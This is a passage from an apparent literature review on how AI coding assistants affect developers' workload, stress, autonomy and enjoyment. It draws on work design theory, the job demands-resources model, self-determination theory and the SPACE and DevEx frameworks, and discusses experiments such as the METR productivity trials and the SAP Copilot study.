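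The strongest evidence comes from *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson. Florida State University's *Working hard or hardly working?* reports that it covered 259 studies and almost 220,000 workers. Simpler tasks generally went with lower satisfaction and lower performance ratings, and more autonomy went with higher satisfaction and better performance. The meta-analysis also shows that different parts of a job matter for different outcomes. Once the motivational characteristics were accounted for, the social ones explained a further 40% of the variation in commitment to the employer and 17% of the variation in job satisfaction. Contextual characteristics then added 16% for stress but only 4% for satisfaction. A tool could therefore alter one of these outcomes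 without much changing the others. However, the studies predate AI assistants, and many of them can show only correlations.

*Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* (Parker and Grote, 2020) applies work design to new technology. It divides a worker's say over the work itself into decisions, timing and methods, the same three parts as SEWELL-CARE's definition of autonomy. The division is useful for coding agents because a developer who hands over a task gives up some say over methods and may gain some over timing.

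Much of Parker and Grote's evidence on automation comes from factories and aircraft, where designers tended to automate whatever they could and leave people to monitor the rest. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. The person steps in only when something goes wrong, with less practice and a poorer grasp of what the machine has been doing. Bainbridge also noted that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which little happens. Pilots of highly automated aircraft have lost manual flying skills for lack of practice, and some regulators recommend that they regularly fly by hand.

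Monitoring is less harmful when the worker has the power to act. In a 1990 study of automated manufacturing, which Parker and Grote describe, operators of the same kind of machine either dealt with problems themselves or watched the machine while specialists fixed it. The operators who dealt with problems had higher wellbeing, and the system performed better, especially where the work was unpredictable. A related principle in human factors research is that people should answer for a process only if they can understand, predict and influence it. A developer who must sign off an agent's change to forty files may not be able to do any of these.

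### Job demands and job resources

Work design research identifies which features of work matter, and the job demands-resources model describes how they combine to produce strain. *Job Demands–Resources Theory* (Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel, 2023) defines job demands as aspects of work that require sustained effort and so take a physical or psychological toll. Job resources are aspects that motivate people, help them reach their goals, reduce the effect of demands or help them learn. For a developer, a long change to review is a demand, while a colleague who can explain the change, or the freedom to review it tomorrow morning, is a resource.

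Demands and resources affect people through different processes. Heavy demands require extra effort, which over time drains people and can lead to exhaustion and illness. Resources satisfy basic psychological needs and so produce engagement, a state of energy and absorption in work that improves performance. Resources also weaken the effect of demands on strain, which Bakker and colleagues call the buffer hypothesis. Under their boost hypothesis, resources increase engagement most when demands are challenging, so autonomy would matter more to a developer with a difficult project than to one with little to do.

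The evidence for the two processes is fairly good. Bakker and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 57 samples that followed 37,324 workers over time. Demands predicted later burnout, and resources mainly predicted later engagement. Another review found that workers with more control and support at work had less emotional exhaustion, and the evidence for these two resources was stronger than for any other factor it examined.

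Strain can also cause more strain, because stressed people concentrate less well and make more mistakes, which create new work. A tired developer might approve an agent's faulty change on Monday and spend Thursday repairing it.

In this model, any feature of work can count as a demand or a resource, and a coding agent can plausibly be both, since it saves typing and adds reviewing. If an evaluator classifies the tool as one or the other only after seeing the results, any result will fit the model. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring the tool's separate effects, such as hours of review or hours of routine work saved, and deciding beforehand which are demands. Bakker and Demerouti discuss whether a resource can be a demand in a 2024 article that answers questions about the theory, also titled *Job Demands–Resources Theory*. Feng and colleagues tested the model in a survey of developers.

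### Self-determination theory

Self-determination theory concerns why people work and how their work affects their wellbeing. *Self-Determination Theory in Work Organizations* (Deci, Olafsen and Ryan, 2017) sets out the theory's central claim that every employee has three basic needs: competence, the feeling of being effective; relatedness, the feeling of belonging with other people; and autonomy, the feeling that their actions are their own. In work design, autonomy instead means how much say the job gives a person.

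Satisfying these needs leads to autonomous motivation, in which people work out of interest or because they see the value of the task. Controlled motivation comes from pressure, whether from a manager or from the person's own guilt. *In search of member needs in coworking spaces* explains that people who dislike a task are still autonomously motivated if they fully accept the reason for doing it. A developer who finds security checks tedious but believes in them is autonomously motivated to do them.

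*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) applied the theory to software engineering students who had leaned heavily on AI and found their work empty. The researchers suggest that the students had lost both autonomy and competence. One student said, "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did". The researchers thought that flow and cognitive load explained the emotional distance the students described less well. The theory fits the students' accounts, but interpreting them afterward is a weaker test than making a prediction in advance.

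Working with AI can also satisfy the need for autonomy. In *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025), an introverted developer preferred an AI tool to a human partner because it was more relaxed, saying "With AI I do not care". The paper interprets this as autonomy through freedom from social pressure. Working with AI may give the same developer less relatedness, or connection with others, though someone who dislikes pair programming may not miss it much.

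The way a tool offers help may also matter. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), which concerns AI advice on decisions in general, hypothesised that an AI that criticises each decision after a person makes it would feel like a micromanager and weaken that person's sense of competence and autonomy. A review assistant that comments on every change works similarly, while a completion tool makes its suggestion before the developer has decided.

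### What the theories predict for three kinds of tool

None of the three theories was designed for coding assistants, so predictions about completion tools, agents and compulsory tools have to be derived from them. Self-determination theory covers motivation more fully than stress.

| Tool | Work design research | Demands-resources model | Self-determination theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion tool the developer chose | Little change in autonomy or stress, because the developer still writes the code | Slightly less stress if the suggestions save more effort than checking them costs; autonomy unchanged | Autonomy and competence stay intact, because the code still feels like the developer's own |
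| Agent the developer chose | Less say over methods, perhaps more over timing; more stress if the developer answers for work they cannot follow or steer | Less stress if saved effort outweighs supervision, more if it does not; existing autonomy softens the strain | Autonomy and competence fall if the work no longer feels like the developer's own, even when the workload is light |
| Any tool the employer requires | Less autonomy and more stress | Less autonomy, so the same demands cause more stress, mostly for busy developers | Autonomy falls, and motivation suffers, unless the developer accepts the reason for the requirement |

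The theories lead to largely similar predictions about completion tools, where developers keep most of their control, but to different ones about agents. If a developer freely chooses an agent and it writes nearly all of the code without trouble during an easy week, the demands-resources model gives little reason to expect strain, because demands are low and the tool is helping. Under self-determination theory, the work could still feel hollow, because the developer may no longer feel responsible for it or good at it. A NASA-TLX score would not capture that feeling, so an evaluator would also have to ask whether the developer feels ownership of the code.

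The theories also make different predictions about compulsory tools. If two developers must use the same agent, one may have a heavy workload but see the point of the rule, while the other has plenty of time but thinks the rule is foolish. The busy developer should suffer more on the demands-resources model, because they have lost some control over how to cope, while the sceptic should suffer more on self-determination theory. A survey to test this among developers under such a rule would need questions on both workload and agreement with the rule, because satisfaction with the tool alone would not distinguish the two cases.

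In SEWELL-CARE, automation is good for a novice like Vinh in every respect, because it raises his performance and lowers his stress. Under self-determination theory, however, a novice who reviews well only because the tool finds the problems may never feel competent, and the students who thought the AI knew more than they did were also novices. Work design research raises a similar concern, since people lose or fail to build skills they don't practise. These predictions could both be true over different periods, as Vinh might be less stressed in his first month but less sure of himself after a year.

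### SPACE and DevEx

These psychological theories treat wellbeing as an outcome in its own right. Software companies more often use two frameworks, SPACE and DevEx, which treat satisfaction, cognitive load and flow as part of productivity.

The SPACE framework divides developer productivity into five dimensions: satisfaction and wellbeing, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, then at GitHub, Microsoft Research and the University of Victoria, introduced it in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021). They argued that no single number can capture productivity, and that teams should measure at least three of the dimensions, including at least one measure of developers' own perceptions. For code review, a team could count completed reviews (activity), time them (performance), judge how thoughtful the comments are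 (communication), check whether requests interrupt coding (efficiency and flow), and ask developers whether their share of reviews is fair (satisfaction).

The measures are useful together because one can improve while another worsens. When many companies made their staff work from home during the Covid-19 pandemic, some measures of activity, such as the number of code changes, went up, but interviews and other qualitative data showed that some developers were struggling and a few were close to burnout. The same could happen when developers start using an assistant. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) notes that high activity without better performance may mean that effort has moved elsewhere in the team, for instance from writing code to reviewing it.

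Researchers rarely use the whole SPACE framework. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), citing a review by Mohamed and colleagues, reports that only 15% of studies of AI and productivity cover more than three of the five dimensions, and that communication is among the neglected ones. A study can therefore cite SPACE and still leave out an assistant's effects on a team.

*DevEx* (short for developer experience), by Noda, Storey and colleagues, is narrower. It reduces 25 factors from earlier research to three dimensions: feedback loops, cognitive load and flow state. A feedback loop is the wait between doing something and learning the result, as when a developer runs tests or asks a colleague for a review. Slow loops interrupt work and cause frustration, and a coding agent adds another loop because the developer must wait for each run to end. *DevEx* also lists autonomy over how one's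 work is structured as a condition for flow, so a compulsory tool could disturb flow even if it never interrupts anyone.

They recommend comparing developers' perceptions with system records. Reviews may come back quickly but still feel disruptive because the requests keep interrupting other work. Developers may be content with a build process that the logs show to be slow.

### Is wellbeing only a means to output?

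A critic of SPACE and DevEx could object that they value wellbeing mainly for what it does for the employer. The DevEx article is subtitled "What Actually Drives Productivity" and presents cognitive load as a problem because it gets in the way of delivering value to customers. It also cites a McKinsey study in which companies with better working environments for developers had revenue growth four to five times that of their competitors. In the SPACE paper, Forsgren, Storey and colleagues suggest measuring satisfaction partly because a drop might be an early sign of burnout and lower productivity. On this reasoning, a manager has no reason to worry about an assistant that exhausts developers if the company can maintain output by replacing those who leave.

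Some newer work partly meets the objection. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a call for researchers to study sustainable productivity, which asks whether gains can last "without undermining the people responsible for producing and assuring software". That question still ties developers' welfare to the gains. The paper itself focuses on how adoption harms developers, including through anxiety about being accountable, a threatened sense of craft and a loss of meaning in their work, which are harms whether or not they affect output.

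Defenders of the frameworks can answer that the SPACE article explicitly gives both better engineering and developers' wellbeing as reasons to care about productivity. They can also answer that an argument about output may be what gets a survey approved, since Forsgren, Kalliamvakou and colleagues observe in *DevEx in Action* that proposals to improve developer experience often fail to win support because business managers question their value. Margaret-Anne Storey, who worked on both frameworks, told The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter, that SPACE was meant to change how people thought and talked about productivity when the industry viewed it narrowly.

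This is a good defence of the frameworks as lists of things to measure, because developers answer a question about exhaustion the same way whatever their employer's motive for asking. The defence is weaker when someone has to act on the answers, because a company that cares only about output can ignore a bad result until output falls.

The defence also relies on a link between experience and output that some accounts overstate. *EngThrive* (2026), which describes a way of putting these frameworks into practice, says that research on developer experience "proved" that improving it leads to better productivity, retention and profitability, but also describes the same research as having quantified statistical relationships between these things. Such relationships could arise because well-run companies have both happier developers and better results. Deci and colleagues remark that research on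 organisations has tended to side with either the employees' wellbeing or the owners' profits, and they offer self-determination theory as a way to serve both. That works only when the two interests coincide, so an evaluation that includes wellbeing in a productivity score may hide cases where they don't.

### *At What Cost?*

*At What Cost?* (Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues, 2026) is a position paper on generative AI and developer wellbeing, written for a software engineering conference in July 2026. It argues that an assistant is a job resource when it takes over routine work, but can also increase the demands of the job. Developers have to check and correct what it produces, which the paper calls "invisible oversight labor" because productivity metrics seldom count it. Managers who see code arriving faster may then expect more features or more projects at once, leaving developers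 with none of the time saved.

The paper's framework makes two additions to the demands-resources model. One is ambidexterity theory, from research on organisations, which concerns exploiting methods that already work while exploring new ones. Too much exploitation can lead to boredom and burnout, and too much exploration to anxiety and overload. A developer who must meet a deadline with familiar tools while learning a new agent faces both pressures. SEWELL-CARE does not cover this strain, which comes from how quickly tools change and would persist even if each tool were easy to use.

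The other addition is ISO/IEC 25019, an international standard for judging the quality of a product in use. It covers the benefits to users, their trust in the product, and freedom from risk, including risks to health. This may be the more practical addition for an evaluator, because harm to the user's health counts as a fault in the product and is reported with its other faults, whereas in the demands-resources model it is a feature of the job, so a tool vendor can leave it to the employer.

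Guizani and colleagues suggest measuring stress, burnout, satisfaction and work-life balance with established survey scales, and cognitive load with NASA-TLX or by how often developers switch tasks. They collected no data of their own, and their framework doesn't predict when an assistant's help will outweigh its demands. They cite the slowdown of open-source developers who used early-2025 tools as part of their evidence for hidden work, but their account of oversight doesn't depend on it, because a tool that speeds developers up can still produce more code for people to check.

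Guizani and colleagues also argue that assistants may change team support and team communication. SEWELL-CARE cannot represent this because it treats both as fixed parts of the context, which the evaluator rates before considering the tool. A junior developer who asks the AI about a bug instead of a senior colleague misses an explanation, a correction and perhaps the start of a mentoring relationship. In the demands-resources model, this is the loss of a resource that protects against exhaustion. The work design meta-analysis found that social characteristics explained much of the variation in people's attachment to their employer, which suggests that members of a team could become more likely to leave even if they reported less effort and no more stress with an assistant.

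## Controlled experiments on workload, stress and enjoyment

The demands-resources model leaves open whether an assistant saves a developer more effort than it adds. Experiments can test this because the researchers decide who works with AI and on which tasks. This prevents keen users from ending up mostly in one group, as they can in a survey. To keep this control, most experiments use short tasks, and many rely on students. Researchers also cannot hide from participants whether they have an assistant, so their expectations may affect every rating they give.

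### The detection-response task

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 computer science students at Colorado State University to read six pieces of Java code, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. Students read one piece of each length without AI and the other with the chat version of Google's Gemini, open in a browser on a second monitor. The researchers varied which pieces each student read with Gemini, so that a harder piece would not count against only one condition.

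To measure mental effort during the reading, the researchers used a detection-response task, a reaction-time test that car researchers use to measure how much a device distracts a driver. Slower responses mean the main task is taking more attention. The signal was a vibration, because a light or sound is more likely to interfere with reading. The procedure had four steps.

1. The experimenter fixed a small vibrating motor to the student's shoulder or arm and a button to the thumb of the weaker hand.
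2. While the student worked, the motor buzzed every three to five seconds, and the student pressed the button on feeling it.
3. The device timed each press. The researchers threw out presses that came within 100 milliseconds as accidents, and counted a signal as missed if no press came within 2,500 milliseconds.
4. They compared the remaining reaction times with and without AI, allowing for differences between students and between pieces of code.

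Typing a prompt makes it physically harder to press the button, which would look like mental effort. An experimenter therefore marked when a student was typing, and the researchers removed those observations after checking the screen recordings. They removed only 2.6% of the observations, but keeping them would have raised the main result from 11.2% to 13.5%.

The students read each piece of code for two and a half to six minutes, depending on its length. They then had a few minutes to answer four multiple-choice questions with the code still visible but without the assistant. Finally, they filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire and gave a single rating of the task's difficulty.

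The experiment produced 8,048 usable reaction times. Because a few very slow responses would distort an average, the researchers analysed the base-2 logarithms of the times. In their model, AI raised this logarithm by 0.1536, which means reaction times were about 11.2% longer with AI (2^0.1536 ≈ 1.112). A student who took 400 milliseconds to respond without Gemini would take about 445 with it.

| Part of the experiment | Rise in reaction time with AI |
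|---|---|
| Everything together | 11.2% |
| Reading the code | 12.7% |
| Answering the questions, with the assistant gone | 6.9% |
| Short pieces | 8.9% |
| Medium pieces | 15.2% |
| Long pieces | 9.5% |

The rise was larger for medium pieces because students reading without AI reacted unusually fast on them, while reaction times with AI stayed high at every length. The students also missed more signals with AI, about 7% compared with 3% without it.

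Neither questionnaire changed significantly. White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra effort, and that a developer who relies on how a tool feels may therefore underestimate the effort it takes. This is a reasonable reading, but "feeling easier" in the title is stronger than the ratings support, since they showed no clear change in either direction. With 20 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference in the ratings. Timing is another possible reason that the ratings and reaction times differed. The students rated each task once, after answering the questions, when the gap in reaction times had shrunk by almost half, so their ratings may have mostly reflected the questions.

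The second monitor probably explains some of the rise. To use Gemini, a student had to look away from the code, remember the line, read the explanation and find the line again. An assistant built into the code editor might take less attention. White and colleagues acknowledge this, but the layout cannot directly explain why reactions were still 6.9% slower when students no longer had the assistant. They suggest that students who relied on the explanations had built a weaker understanding of the code and had to work harder on the questions.

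The students' comments give this some support. About a quarter let the explanations replace the code, and one wrote, "I then almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code." But most used Gemini as a guide and checked its explanations against the code. Alternatively, the extra effort of the reading phase may have tired people for the next few minutes. A third condition, with a person's written explanation on the second monitor and no AI, would show how much of the rise comes from reading two screens.

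The participants' inexperience also limits the result. Half of them never or rarely used a language model, so they were learning to use the assistant while trying to understand the code. Professionals might need less effort to write prompts, or they might put more effort into checking because they know what can go wrong. Students with more years of Java showed the same rise as those with fewer, but 16 of the 20 had between one and four years, a narrow range for predicting how an engineer with ten years of experience would fare.

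The questions were also too easy to show whether the extra effort was worthwhile. Students scored 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, and about half of all tasks received full marks. With scores this high, even a tool that deepens understanding cannot raise them much. Slower reactions can reflect wasted effort, such as rereading a wordy explanation, or close engagement that helps a person remember. White and colleagues think wasted effort is more likely here but concede that their scores cannot show which it was. With harder code, the assistant might have helped enough to justify the extra attention.

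### Signals from the brain, eyes and skin

An experiment in which students wrote code suggested the opposite. For *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues recruited 60 computer science students, 34 at the University of Bari in Italy and 26 at the IT University of Copenhagen. The study was a registered report, so reviewers approved its hypotheses and planned analysis before the researchers collected the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and publish only the favorable ones.

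Each student wrote two small Java programs from diagrams, one that chose between Wi-Fi and mobile data for a phone and one that ran an online shopping cart. They had 20 minutes for each program, and for one of the two they could use ChatGPT (running the small model GPT-4o mini) in a pane beside the code editor. A headset recorded electrical activity in every student's brain, and an eye tracker followed their gaze. The students in Bari also wore a wristband that recorded skin conductance and heart rhythm. After each program, all the students filled in NASA-TLX.

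The main brain measure was the ratio of theta waves (four to eight cycles a second) to alpha waves (eight to twelve). Theta waves tend to strengthen and alpha waves to weaken as a task gets more demanding, so the ratio rises with mental effort. The ratio was clearly lower with ChatGPT on the first program, but the difference had disappeared by the second. On the second program, students blinked more with ChatGPT. People tend to blink less when they read a screen intently, so Burelli and colleagues interpret both results as signs that the students put in less mental effort when the model wrote part of the code.

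The differences were small. AI and task order together accounted for about 2% of the variation in the brain ratio, and the differences between individual students were far larger. The researchers added blink rate after registering their plan because other studies had linked it to cognitive load, so that finding lacks the protection that registration gives the others.

Skin conductance and heart rhythm, the signals most closely tied to stress, did not differ significantly between the two conditions. This is direct evidence that ChatGPT did not make the work markedly more or less stressful, but only for 34 students doing 20-minute exercises without pay or marks, who had much less to lose than a developer who has to approve an agent's change before a release.

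Early in the unaided task, students with higher baseline skin conductance tended to write better programs, and those with larger momentary jumps tended to write worse ones. Neither pattern appeared when students used ChatGPT. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that skin conductance means the same thing when people program with an assistant as when they program alone.

The researchers had planned to measure success by the share of tests passed and by time. No student's program compiled and ran against the tests, so they graded by hand how much of each program was correct. Every student used the full 20 minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower effort went with faster work.

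Burelli and colleagues tested whether students' NASA-TLX ratings matched the quality of their code, and whether the match was better with or without AI. None of their four hypotheses concerned whether AI lowered the ratings. Students' ratings of their own performance and effort were related to their grades in both conditions, which suggests that people using ChatGPT could still judge how they were doing. Only the results for physical demand differed between conditions. Without AI, students who rated it above the middle of the group wrote worse code, but with AI there was no such link. Burelli and colleagues take this as a reason to analyse the six scales separately. The advice is sound, but physical demand is an odd basis for it, because programming at a desk takes so little exertion that an above-average rating may still be low.

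The different tasks may explain why the two experiments found different effects on effort. Students answering questions about code still need to understand it, so an explanation gives them more to read and check, while students writing a program can let the model write some of it. The participants also differed, since 82% of the students in Bari and Copenhagen used AI every day. The instruments may also measure different things, because reaction times show how much attention is left over, while the brain ratio reflects how hard working memory is engaged. Giving the same people both kinds of task with both instruments would separate these explanations.

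### Suggestions, chat and the cost of combining them

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* describes two controlled sessions, held three working days apart, for 22 employees of the software company SAP in California, most of them software engineers. In each session, they worked alone on six short tasks: coding, debugging, documentation, unit tests (small checks on parts of a program), a summary and brainstorming. Half did the first session without GitHub Copilot, and everyone had it in the second. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. After each task, the developers filled in NASA-TLX, which the researchers scored without weighting, and then watched a one-minute nature film to keep strain from carrying over into the next task.

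The developers could use Copilot's suggestions, its chat or both. The researchers reviewed about 66 hours of screen recordings to see which the developers chose, and compared each choice with working unaided.

| How the developer used Copilot | Rated workload | Time taken | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | Lower | Shorter | No clear difference |
| Chat only | Lower | Shorter | Higher |
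| Both in the same task | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The model's estimates put workload scores roughly 45% lower with suggestions alone and a third lower with chat alone. Suggestions appear where the developer is already typing, which may explain why they took the least effort. Chat uses more of the surrounding code, and the researchers think this is why it helped people finish. They caution that the summary and brainstorming tasks could only be done with chat or unaided, which complicates the comparison between chat and suggestions.

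Developers who used both features in one task lost the benefit. The researchers blame switching between the features, which interrupts developers and makes them think about the problem in a new way. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* adds that weighing up the options itself takes effort.

In the recordings, developers mostly switched features after an unsatisfying result from the first one, so a task that went badly could have caused both the switching and the high workload rating. In that case, sticking to one feature would not have helped. The same problem affects the finding that Copilot saved time for up to 13 suggestions or six chat prompts but mostly slowed developers down beyond that, because people keep prompting when earlier prompts have failed. Randomly assigning developers to suggestions, chat or both would separate the effect of switching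 from the effect of a difficult task, but the SAP developers chose which features to use.

The controlled comparison was less favourable to Copilot. Task times did not differ significantly between the group that began without it and the group that had it throughout, or between the first session and the second. With 22 people, the study could easily have missed a real time saving. Still, the clear benefits in the table come from comparing tasks by how developers chose to work on them, so they are weaker evidence of cause than a controlled comparison would provide.

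The tasks were also easy. They came from a benchmark of small programming problems and took less than six minutes on average without Copilot. On ordinary working days between the sessions, the same developers rated tasks with AI as more demanding than tasks without it. A tool could plausibly make a five-minute exercise easier but make an afternoon's work on a large codebase harder by adding checking and switching.

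### Frustration and enjoyment

After their first use of Copilot in the sessions, the SAP developers tended to agree that programming with it made them feel less frustrated and less stressed. Their satisfaction was more moderate, at 3.72 out of 5 for suggestions and 3.4 for chat. The questions were all phrased in Copilot's favour, and half the group had used it for only two short practice tasks when they answered, so the ratings are only first impressions.

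A question about work in general, asked before the sessions, drew the most disagreement. Ten of the 22 did not agree that AI made them feel more fulfilled at work, although all of them found it helpful with monotonous tasks. The researchers suggest that the tools are taking over parts of the job that developers enjoy, such as writing code by hand. If so, a tool can reduce both frustration and fulfilment, and asking about only one of them would be misleading.

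Some of the frustration comes from unrequested help. One SAP participant planned to turn off the automatic suggestions after the study. Some Copilot users in *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* (2026) complained of suggestions that appeared unprompted or went beyond what they wanted, while others liked the automatic suggestions. It is unclear from these complaints whether the interruption or the poor quality of the suggestions caused the annoyance.

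An experiment could test whether control over timing affects developers' stress by keeping the tool the same and changing only who starts the exchange. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (Guglielmi, Arnoudova and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for such an experiment, comparing automatic suggestions with ones that developers request. No results appear to have been published by December 2026. They would still be useful even though agents now do much of the work that completion tools did, because agents also ask for permission at moments the developer has not chosen. If developers were calmer with requested suggestions of the same quality, the benefit would come from control over timing, one of the three parts of autonomy in work design research.

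*Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024), the main early trial of enjoyment in a real workplace, combined surveys, a randomised trial and a three-week diary study at a large multinational software company. After regular use, developers saw the AI tools as significantly more useful and enjoyable than before, but their trust in the code the tools wrote did not change. They also found unexpected uses for the tools, such as trying out ideas and asking the assistant instead of searching the web.

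The tools in Butler's trial are now several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest. It does show that developers can come to enjoy a tool without trusting it more, probably because enjoyment and trust have different sources. A tool may be pleasant to use because it takes over dull work, while trust depends on how often the developer finds mistakes, and three weeks of use will turn up many. However, Butler measured enjoyment of the tools over only three weeks, so novelty may have contributed, and the enjoyment might fade within six months.

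### The gap between estimated and measured time

In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, open-source developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who, according to Willison's account of the trial, worked on tasks from their own projects. The developers listed 246 tasks that they meant to do anyway, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task.

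The developers forecast that AI would shorten the work by 24%. Afterwards they still estimated that it had saved 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers' estimates implied 48. They misjudged the effect even though they knew their projects well and had just done the work.

Lower effort is one possible reason for the error. White and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which people expected AI to speed up simple tasks, but it made no difference to how long they took. The experimenters suggested that the work felt quicker because it took less mental effort. If the same thing happened in METR's trial, the developers' estimates reflected how the work felt, though they were poor evidence of how long it took. A manager who wants to know whether AI makes the team's work feel easier should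 still ask about effort directly instead of inferring it from guesses about speed.

The slowdown result dates from early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the new recruits had finished their tasks 4% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. The ten returning developers were 18% faster, reversing the earlier result. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not claimed the 18% as its new estimate, as some readers had assumed. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) called the new data an unreliable signal of the tools' effect.

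The trial had broken down because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for some of their tasks. Developers who expect AI to help them a lot have the most reason to avoid a study that may forbid it, or to hold back the tasks where it would help most. The study is then left with the people and tasks that AI helps least, so it underestimates the time saved. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 to widen recruitment, which may have made it easier to refuse.

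TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample. The speedup was 12% for tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. The reanalysis could not include the tasks that developers had kept out of the study, but it suggests that developers have some idea of where AI will help them, even if they misjudge how much. Their forecasts may therefore be more useful for choosing which tasks to give to an assistant than for estimating the total time saved.

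Respondents to METR's May 2026 survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027 (METR, 2026). METR was measuring a slowdown among open-source developers in the same months as the first estimate, but the survey asked about value rather than speed, and its respondents were a different group. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it examined. METR thinks they may have had the earlier gap in mind, which would mean that people who know about the error correct for it.

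METR now thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as calling its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the gain. The 19% slowdown from the first trial is therefore no guide to the agents of late 2026, which are far more capable than the tools tested then. The finding that people misjudge their own speed has held up better, since METR still warns that developers' reports of very high speedups can be quite unreliable.

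The developers' refusal to work without AI is also evidence about their experience. They turned down paid work rather than give up the tool, which cost them more than ticking "satisfied" on a form, but this does not show why they preferred working with AI. They may have been much faster with it or found the work more pleasant, and some may have lost the habit of working unaided. Bowley describes the refusal as reliance. An evaluator would want to know the reason, because a developer who keeps using a tool out of enjoyment is better off than one who keeps using it because working without it has become too hard.

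The refusal also makes this kind of experiment harder to repeat. If experienced developers will not accept a condition without AI, the remaining volunteers will be an unusual group. Researchers can still compare different assistants, or different ways of using one, as Guglielmi and colleagues plan to do. Such comparisons can show which option is less stressful, but not whether developers would have been calmer without AI.

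### Autonomy, commitment and burnout

The results of these experiments cover effort, frustration, enjoyment and time. None establishes how an assistant affects a developer's autonomy, commitment or burnout, largely because of how the experiments were designed.

In many of these studies, each person works both with and without AI and is compared with themselves. This suits reaction times, which change within seconds, but not slow effects such as burnout. In METR's trial, a developer might have AI for one task and not for the next in the same week, so if a developer had been exhausted by the end, nobody could have told which tasks were responsible. An experiment on burnout would have to keep some people with the tool and others without it for months, and many developers would now refuse to go without it.

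It would also need many more people. Researchers often express a difference between two groups as *d*, the gap between their averages divided by the spread of scores within a group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual level of significance, a simple comparison of two groups needs roughly

people in each group = 16 ÷ d²

Managers, deadlines and life at home also affect burnout, so a coding tool's own effect might well be small. If *d* were 0.2, each group would need 16 ÷ 0.04, or 400 people. Measuring everyone's burnout at the start could halve that number if the first scores predicted the later ones well, but even 200 a group is far more than the 57 developers in METR's second trial. White and colleagues needed only 20 students because they compared each student with themselves. Using a standard approximation, they calculated that they could reliably detect differences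 of about 0.66 or more.

Autonomy is also hard to study in experiments, because researchers normally remove it for every participant by choosing the task, the tool, the time limit and often the room. A volunteer may not mind this for an hour, but an employee whose manager issues the same instructions for a year may mind a great deal. To test the effect of autonomy, researchers would have to vary the choice itself, for example by letting half of the participants pick their assistant and assigning the same assistants to the other half. Both groups would then have equally good tools, so any difference in motivation would come from having had a choice. Self-determination theory predicts such a difference even when the workload is the same, so the experiment would also test the theory.

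Laboratory studies of students cannot measure attachment to an employer, because the students have no employer. Dedication to a task is easier to measure in one sitting, since researchers can time how long people work on a difficult fault before they give up or accept a poor fix. The Bari and Copenhagen tasks could not show this because they had a 20-minute limit. Without the limit, the researchers could have seen whether students with ChatGPT gave up sooner than students working alone.

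## Studies of everyday work: diaries, wristbands, logs and repeated questionnaires

Researchers who study ordinary work give up control over the task and the tool, but they can observe the deadlines, meetings and half-understood codebases that laboratory studies leave out. The main studies of this kind cover periods of three working days, six months and two years.

### Three working days at SAP

Between the two controlled sessions at SAP in spring 2025, the developers went back to their normal jobs for three days and kept a diary. For each task, they recorded the start and end times, whether they had used generative AI, how productive they had felt, and how mentally demanding the task was on a scale from 1 to 7. One developer did not follow the procedure, so Brandebusemeyer and colleagues analysed 382 tasks from the other 21.

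They sorted the tasks into development work such as coding, debugging and reviewing, collaboration such as meetings and messages, and everything else, including lunch breaks. According to *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, which covers the same diaries, the developers used AI in 54.6% of development tasks but in about 8% of other tasks. A comparison of tasks with and without AI would therefore mostly have been between development work and other activities.

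Some people rate almost everything 5 and others almost everything 3. If the high raters also happened to use AI more, AI would look demanding even if it made no difference to anyone. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which accounts for each person giving many ratings. It gives each developer a personal starting level, known as a random effect, and estimates how far a rating tends to move from that level when the task involves AI, belongs to a particular category or takes longer. These shared influences, known as fixed effects, are estimated together.

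| Difference between two tasks | Difference in rated cognitive load (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| AI used, compared with not used | 1.0 higher |
| Development, compared with collaboration | 0.6 higher |
| Development, compared with other activities | 1.4 higher |
| One hour longer | 0.4 higher |

AI use was associated with about the same rise in load as adding well over two hours to a task. AI use, task category and task length together explained 32% of the variation in the ratings. Adding each person's starting level raised this to 46%, which left more than half of the variation unexplained. AI use accounted for only 4.7% of the variation that category and length did not explain.

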